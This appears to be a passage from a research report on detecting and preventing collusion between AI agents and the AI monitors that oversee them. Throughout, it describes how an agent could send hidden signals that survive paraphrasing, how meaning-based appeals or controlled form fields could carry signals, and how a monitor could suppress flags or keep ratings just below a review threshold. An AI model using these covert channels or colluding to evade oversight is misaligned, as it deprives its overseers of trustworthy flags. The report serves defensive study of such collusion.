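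Long texts are difficult because the remaining bits add up. Even at *f* = 0.4, a thousand choices could carry 29 bits, enough to identify one item among 500 million. Raising *f* to 0.45 cuts this to seven bits, but a text four times as long would bring it back to 29. The log of a long programming session could easily contain thousands of such choices.

Very short signals are difficult for a different reason. An agent may need to send only one bit, meaning "let this pass". At *f* = 0.4, the formula allows one bit for about every 35 choices, although a reliable signal would need more choices. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks and systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough. It argues that the usual measure of capacity is therefore inadequate. An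 oversight stack may be the first kind, since a single bit could be enough to suppress a flag.

An average value of *f* can also be misleading. Suppose the rewriter chooses freely at 900 places but never changes the other 100, perhaps because they contain technical terms. The average *f* is 0.45, which suggests a limit of seven bits, but the unchanged places could carry 100 bits. A company should therefore look for the kinds of wording that its rewriter leaves unchanged.

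### What is left of a watermark

Research on watermarks gives a rough idea of how well hidden signals survive rewriting. A developer can slightly bias a model's word choices so that someone with the right detector can later recognise its text. People who want to remove this watermark can paraphrase the text, much as a rewriter would.

Early studies by Sadasivan and colleagues in 2023 and Krishna and colleagues in 2024 found that paraphrasing could defeat watermark detectors, according to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025). These findings are now mainly of historical interest, but some later tests had similar results. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025), detectors for two watermarks were right only 50.0 and 51.5 per cent of the time after paraphrasing, about as good as guessing.

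Other watermarks survive paraphrasing better. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested two on passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), with detectors set to raise false alarms on about 1 per cent of ordinary texts. After one paraphrase, the detectors still found one watermark in 25 per cent of the passages and the other in 32 per cent. After three, those figures fell to 12 and 17 per cent.

Even with a detection rate of 25 per cent, an agent is likely to get a signal through if it marks many messages. If it marked ten, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of detection, the receiver would detect at least one 94 per cent of the time. With ten unmarked messages, the receiver would see a false signal only about 10 per cent of the time. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise found that paraphrasing weakened a watermark but that the signal became stronger again in longer texts.

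Repeated rewriting helps, but how much depends on the detector. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) paraphrased texts eight times in a row. Detectors that judged the text as a whole lost accuracy fastest, while those that looked for evidence in separate passages kept more of their accuracy.

The most effective rewriter in *OpenMarkX* had access to the watermark's secret detector or key. It wrote eight versions of each passage and kept the one with the weakest signal, which reduced detection to 0 and 3 per cent. A company that suspects an unknown signal has no such detector or key. It also can't assume that a signal between two AI models would survive rewriting about as well as a watermark does, because the models might use a quite different kind of signal.

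### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also influence each other through hidden patterns when one trains on another's output. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model acquires a trait of its "teacher" from text that has no apparent connection with the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on these numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful behaviour also passed to students through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed those with negative associations.

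In these experiments, a model's weights change as it trains on thousands of examples. A monitor's weights stay the same when it only reads a message, so subliminal learning isn't evidence that the message could change its verdict. The finding matters most if a company trains its monitor on text written by the agent's model, because the monitor might acquire the agent's inclinations.

The effect occurs mainly between models with the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's output shifts the student's in a similar direction. Different models represent concepts differently, so the same data may not produce the same preference in another model. Still, *Regularization Amplifies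 Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between models with different starting points.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to a common training method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same number of examples from a teacher that loved cats. A student named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87 per cent of the time when only the smallest add-on was trained. But full training could also transfer the preference if the student saw far more data, so a company can't rely on full training to prevent the effect.

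Paraphrasing has had mixed results as a remedy. Schrodi and colleagues found less transfer when they paraphrased the prompts in the training data, but Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that this often failed to stop it. Yanagisawa and colleagues left the teacher's answers unchanged, so the hidden pattern in them remained. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a rewriter that restates the answers. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), paraphrasing the training data reduced the transfer of a preference only marginally, perhaps because the data contained subtle hints in its meaning.

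Gisler and colleagues' experiment suggests another danger, that the rewriter may add its own pattern. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. A second model discarded inaccurate versions. The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with copies trained on paraphrases by a model without the preference.

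Copies that had learned from the dolphin-loving model chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often, and the difference for eagles was 11 points. Two other animals gained only two or three points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. The preference for dolphins spread almost as strongly when the sentences insulted dolphins. A company that wants to clean training data for a monitor should therefore not use the agent's own model to do it.

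### A rewriter that reveals hidden reasoning

The closest test of a rewriter in oversight concerns a model's written reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare how much two readers gain from the same text. The receiver can use any hidden content, while the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability, doesn't know how to. Suppose that the text raises the receiver's accuracy on a task by *R* percentage points and the sentinel's by *S*. The share of useful information that the sentinel can't use is then

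1 − S/R

In one test, the receiver gained 52 points and the sentinel gained 37, so the hidden share was 29 per cent (1 − 37/52). When the sentinel had no training in hidden reasoning, the share was 92 per cent.

Current models have only early abilities of this kind, so Anwar and colleagues trained some to hide their reasoning while working out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips. They then trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning so that the sentinel could use it, with a penalty whenever the rewrite changed the receiver's answer. This nearly closed the gap between the sentinel and the receiver. A paraphraser trained without the goal of closing the gap helped the sentinel much less.

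The successful rewriter translated the hidden content into terms the sentinel could use instead of erasing it. A company would often prefer this, because a reviewer could then see what the agent had tried to communicate. The coin task had a known right answer, so the receiver's accuracy showed that it had used the hidden content. A colluding monitor, however, might show that it had understood a signal only by staying silent about a harmful action, and that silence could also be an honest mistake.

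A monitor's relationship to the agent may affect what the monitor can read. In another of Anwar and colleagues' tests, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 understood more of the hidden reasoning of a specially trained GPT-4.1 than sentinels based on GPT-5 did. The shared model may have helped, although the researchers suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. If a monitor understands models from its own family better, it could catch signals that others miss, but an agent could also signal to it more easily.

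Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic has used paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning in its own models. The company trains one copy of a base model on a model's original reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have contained useful hidden content that the paraphrase removed, or the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step. If the copies do equally well, any hidden content may have survived the paraphrase, or the base model may have failed to learn how to use it.

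None of these studies put a rewriter between a working agent and its monitor and then measured whether the monitor raised more flags, so there is little direct evidence on how rewriting affects AI monitors.

### Lost details and signals in the content

A rewriter can remove detail that a monitor needs, for example by turning "skipped the restore test to save time" into "streamlined the backup". In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, one judge accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences as faithful, and a second judge rejected about 2 per cent of them. If each sentence had an independent 2 per cent chance of being distorted, a 50-sentence summary would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one distortion, though most distortions might not matter.

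Suppose a monitor would raise 90 justified flags if it were honest, but signals from the agent lead it to suppress ten. If rewriting blocks all the signals but hides 2 per cent of the harmful actions, the company receives about 88 flags instead of 80. If there was no collusion, rewriting reduces the number from 90 to about 88. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile only if the signals would prevent more flags than the rewriter's mistakes do.

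The company also has to trust the rewriter. A model that is reluctant to get an agent shut down might soften the evidence against that agent. The company should keep the originals where neither the agent nor the rewriter can change them, so that a person can check what the rewriter left out.

Some text can't be freely reworded. One changed character can turn a harmless command into a destructive one, so the monitor needs the agent's exact commands. A program can standardise the layout of code and remove comments, but the agent still has some freedom in how it writes the code itself.

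Even a perfect paraphrase preserves a signal carried by the meaning. In *SAMark* (2026), a watermark based on meaning remained detectable under heavy paraphrasing, while most of the others tested did not. An agent could likewise signal through its choice of which harmless facts to mention. If its summary says that a bad review would end its service, a faithful rewriter will repeat that appeal in different words.

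Redaction, which deletes material the monitor doesn't need, can remove such an appeal. But the company has to decide what the monitor needs, and an attempt to influence the monitor may itself be worth flagging. The rewriter could send the deleted passage to a human reviewer instead of discarding it.

A stricter method is to replace the agent's summary with a short form that an ordinary program fills in from the log. A form with ten yes-or-no fields, such as whether the restore test ran, can carry at most ten bits, however the agent writes. But the form leaves out any harm that nobody thought to ask about, and the agent could use even one field as a signal if it can control that field through its actions.

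To limit the loss of detail, a company can run one copy of the monitor on the original text and another on the rewritten version, and investigate if either raises a flag. This has the usual drawbacks of a second monitor, but if a rewriter's mistake obscures a harmful action, the copy reading the original can still catch it.

Comparing the two sets of verdicts can also expose a signal, much as altering the telegram did. If the monitor flags clearly more planted cases in the rewritten version than in the original, the company should suspect that the original wording made it lenient. If the monitor does better on the original, the rewriter has probably removed useful evidence. Equal results would not rule out a signal, because one carried by the content could have influenced the verdicts on both versions.

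## Detecting collusion in records and in models' internal states

Some collusion will get past any precaution, but it may still leave traces. An investigator can search a database of overseers' reports months later for patterns that honest work would rarely produce. If the overseer is an AI model, the investigator may also be able to study its internal states during the work.

### Reports just inside a limit

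When the next step depends on whether a figure is within a limit, a lenient overseer only has to alter the figure enough to bring it within the limit. The figures then bunch just inside the limit, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did.

Suppose a monitor rates the risk of each session from 0 to 100, and a person reads every session rated 70 or higher. The table shows one month's ratings near the limit. The expected numbers are what we would see if the number of ratings in each group fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

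| Rating | Sessions expected | Sessions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 200 | 200 |
| 65–69 | 167 | 247 |
| 70–74 | 133 | 53 |
| 75–79 | 100 | 100 |

About 80 sessions that should have reached a person seem to have ended up just below the limit.

Ratings can bunch just below the limit without collusion. The monitor may tend to give ratings of 65 whatever the limit is, or the agent may have learned to keep its work just under the limit, in which case the ratings are accurate. To check, the company could tell the monitor, but not the agent, that the limit is now 60. If the ratings then bunch below 60, the monitor is adjusting them. Looking for bunching won't catch a monitor that rates a dangerous session at 20 instead of 69.

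### Reports that a second measurement contradicts

A second measurement can catch that monitor because it compares the rating with the session itself. Two honest readers will often disagree about a session, but their differences should go in both directions and mostly cancel out. If their ratings typically differ by 20 points, the average difference over 100 sessions should usually be within 4 points of zero. A monitor whose ratings average 10 points below the second reader's is therefore more lenient than that reader.

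But the second reader might be unusually strict. In that case, the gap should be about the same for every agent the monitor read. If the monitor rates one agent far too low and the others correctly, strictness can't explain the gap.

### Leniency towards one party

To look for favouritism, an investigator can split each score into parts:

score = overall average + overseer effect + subject effect + pair effect + chance

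The overseer effect is how strictly an overseer scores all subjects. The subject effect is how a subject scores with all overseers. The pair effect is whatever is specific to that overseer and subject as a pair.

Here are the average risk ratings that three monitors gave three agents.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor A** | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| **Monitor B** | 40 | 32 | 30 |
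| **Monitor C** | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Monitor B rates agents X and Z 10 points lower than A does and 10 points higher than C does. If B followed the same pattern with Y, it would give Y a 50, but it gives Y a 32, so the pair effect is −18. The lowest rating in the table, C's 20 for agent Z, isn't suspicious, because C is lenient with every agent and all the monitors give Z low ratings.

The investigator should leave the suspicious pair out when calculating the expected rating. B's average of 34 and Y's average of 44 both include the pair's odd rating, and the overall average is 38. A program that used these averages would expect a rating of 34 + 44 − 38 = 40 and find a gap of only 8.

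The number of sessions matters too. If ratings within a pair typically vary by 20 points and each pair has 100 sessions, the estimated pair effect has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an effect of 18 points. With ten sessions per pair, the standard error is about 9.5 points, and chance could easily produce an effect that large in one of the nine pairs.

### Why assignment has to be random

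Suppose monitor B reads only agent Y's edits to documentation, while A and C read Y's work on databases. B's low rating could then be accurate. The investigator can compare ratings of similar work, but only as far as the records describe that work. If a program instead assigns a monitor to each session at random, every monitor gets a similar mix of Y's work, and a large pair effect must come from the pairing itself.

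Even then, B and Y may share a blind spot without colluding, much as judges overrate models from their own provider.

When assignment is supposed to be random, investigators can also test whether it really is. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues did this for Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, in *Corruption in Customs* (2021). Under the official rules, software assigns import declarations to inspectors at random, adjusting for each inspector's productivity. Brokers file the declarations for importers, and if assignment is random, no broker's declarations should keep going to the same inspector.

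The port had 16 inspectors on average, and a typical broker filed 173 declarations in half a year. If the inspectors worked equally fast, each would handle about 11 of that broker's declarations. With about 46 brokers, there were 736 possible inspector-broker pairs. Even across all of them, chance would produce a count of 30 or more less than once in a thousand half-years.

Chalendard and colleagues found that 10 per cent of declarations went to inspectors in breach of the rule requiring random assignment. These declarations had more of the features that usually go with tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Without the signs of evasion, the leniency could have meant that the goods were harmless. The researchers estimate that the port would have collected 3 per cent more tax without these non-random assignments.

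The researchers never saw a bribe being paid. They infer that brokers paid computer staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. The best evidence came when an outside organisation took over the random draw and the unusual pairings of brokers and inspectors almost disappeared. The pairings returned a few months later because staff were keeping 7.2 per cent of declarations out of the draw. An AI company that assigns monitors at random should therefore compare the sessions in the draw with a complete list of sessions.

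Ordinary performance figures would have been misleading, because the corrupt inspectors handled the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax on paper than their colleagues. This made them harder to catch, according to a World Bank blog post.

### Probes and what they can detect

Records contain only what an overseer reported. When the overseer is an AI model, a company can also record the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to recognise some property of what the model is doing.

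To build a probe for collusion, researchers collect activations from agents they know are colluding and from agents they know are honest. They then use a standard statistical method to give each number in the activations a weight, so that the weighted total tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents. They score a new agent by computing the same weighted total from its activations.

Collusion involves more than one party, so the scores have to be combined. Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1. An investigator could look at the highest score, 2.1, or subtract the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If all four scored 2, the highest score would still look alarming, but the difference would be zero. Equal scores like these might mean the topic of discussion had raised all of them.

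*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on four freely available models. Its benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, in which a committee of four agents discusses a choice and votes. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two agents instructed to collude. They trained probes on 16 fields and tested them on the remaining one.

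They then trained probes on the whole committee task and applied them to tasks not used in training. Six were group tasks, including code review and news framing, and another was a card game in which two agents coordinated covertly. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Committee, new field | Other group tasks | Card game |
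|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best figures are impressive, but no method was best in every case, and a company would have to choose one in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B, the group-task figures cover only three of the six tasks, because on the other three the model refused to collude or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.

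AUROC can overstate how well a detector works when false alarms must be rare. In the group tasks with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusion when the threshold allowed 1 per cent false alarms. This figure is rough, because one false alarm among the benchmark's 36 honest runs of these tasks is already a rate of almost 3 per cent.

In a further test, which was closer to oversight, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check. Nobody told them to collude, yet the researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of the five detection methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than chance. An AI judge found stated reasoning about collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly, in which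 case there was no collusion to detect.

### Three pitfalls in testing probes

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be collusion. In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, investigated this with 1,476 code reviews and 2,500 committee discussions based on the same 50 scenarios.

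They added agents that resemble colluders. Some received the collusion instruction along with a note saying they had decided not to take part, and they refused. Others used a private channel for honest purposes, such as making sure the committee looked at all the evidence. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and did little better at distinguishing them from honest coordinators (0.60).

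Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose negative examples included refusers and honest coordinators. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text and scored the same replies again, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe had mostly been detecting the instruction, though part of the drop may have occurred because the text without the instruction was unlike anything in its training.

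Another pitfall is scoring a discussion for collusion after the vote. Collusion succeeds when the colluders vote for their chosen option, so the votes reveal it. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for that option scored 0.990 without using any model's internal states. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing. AI judges that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

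The third pitfall is overstating the advantage of probes over monitors that read text. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so the public text held little evidence of collusion. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, even a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 per cent of attempts. The stronger probe caught 86 per cent, but much of its lead came from access to an instruction that the text monitors never saw.

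Probes can still be useful despite these findings. Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents identical instructions and let each decide whether to collude, so the instructions could not reveal which agents were colluding. A probe trained on these choices still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best version caught 45 per cent of attempts. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

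In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave them no instruction. The stronger probe separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its old threshold, it also flagged 21 per cent of the honest runs. It may have been reacting to some other trace of the training.

There is still little evidence that probes can detect suppressed flags. Nobody instructs a monitor to ignore the deleted restore test, so a probe that recognises instructions would probably miss this case. A useful test would compare sessions in which the monitor knowingly withheld a flag with sessions in which it failed to notice the problem. Probes also require access to activations, which a company usually lacks when it rents its monitor from another developer. The company may therefore have to choose between a monitor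 that is less closely related to the agent and one whose activations it can read.

### Why most alerts may be wrong

Suppose 1 pairing in 1,000 colludes, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those that do but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 pairings, it would catch 95 of the 100 that collude and raise 999 false alarms among the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9 per cent, would be correct.

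In general, if a share *b* of pairings collude, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, the share of alerts that are right is

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

| Pairings that collude | Collusion caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38% | 1% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
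| 1 in 20 | 95% | 1% | 83% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few colluders. Applying the detector only where there is already reason for suspicion, as in the last row, also helps. Nobody knows the rate of collusion among AI monitors and agents, so a company should try several values of *b* before deciding what an alert means.

The false-alarm rate may also be wrong. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms produced false-alarm rates of 2.5 per cent in one direction and 4.0 per cent in the other. At 4 per cent, only about one alert in 40 would be right if 1 pairing in 1,000 colluded. The company can reset the threshold using ordinary sessions from the new task if nearly all of them are honest.

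A second test can make alerts more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 real cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90 per cent of the remaining alerts will be right. But if half the false alarms also set off the second test, only about 15 per cent will be right. Running another probe on the same activations could easily repeat the first test's false alarms. Having a person re-read the sessions is more likely to produce independent errors.

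### What should follow an alert

An alert is only a reason to look again, and the Chicago school system provides a good model for how to do that. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) developed a way to find classrooms where staff altered pupils' answers on standardised tests. They looked for unusually large gains in scores and strange patterns of answers, such as identical blocks in many pupils' papers or pupils who failed easy questions but got hard ones right.

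In spring 2002, the school system used this method to decide which classes should take another version of the test. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports that the system retested 117 classrooms a few weeks after the original exam. Specially trained staff from the central office ran the retests and guarded the answer sheets closely.

The selection also included classes that nobody suspected. Some had made large gains without strange answers, and others were chosen at random. These comparison groups were essential because luck often raises high scores, so they usually drop somewhat on a retest even when nobody has cheated. The suspected classes lost much of their gains, while both comparison groups kept almost all of theirs. If luck or a harder retest had caused the drop, the unsuspected classes with large gains should have dropped too.

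The school system then investigated 29 classrooms. This was necessary because a retest can show that the original scores were false, but not whether a teacher, a principal or someone else changed them. Jacob and Levitt also retested four classes after anonymous allegations, and their method would not have flagged any of them. A company should therefore follow up tips from staff even when the statistics look normal.

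If monitor B's ratings of agent Y set off an alert, the company should first secure the logs so that neither can alter them. In the meantime, it can assign Y's new sessions to other monitors, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A person should then re-rate a sample of the sessions that B read, mixed with sessions from unsuspected pairs that also received low ratings and from randomly chosen pairs. The person shouldn't know which group each session came from.

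If the new ratings for B and Y are about 18 points higher and the others hardly change, the leniency is real. The company can then plant cases under other agents' names to test whether B has a blind spot. If B doesn't, the company should examine B's written reasoning, its messages with Y, and any other monitors that share its model.

The company can also use the randomly chosen pairs to estimate how much its detector misses. Even if people check 300 pairs that raised no alert and find nothing wrong, as many as 1 in 100 such pairs could still be colluding. They would have to check about 3,000 and still find nothing to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with reasonable confidence.
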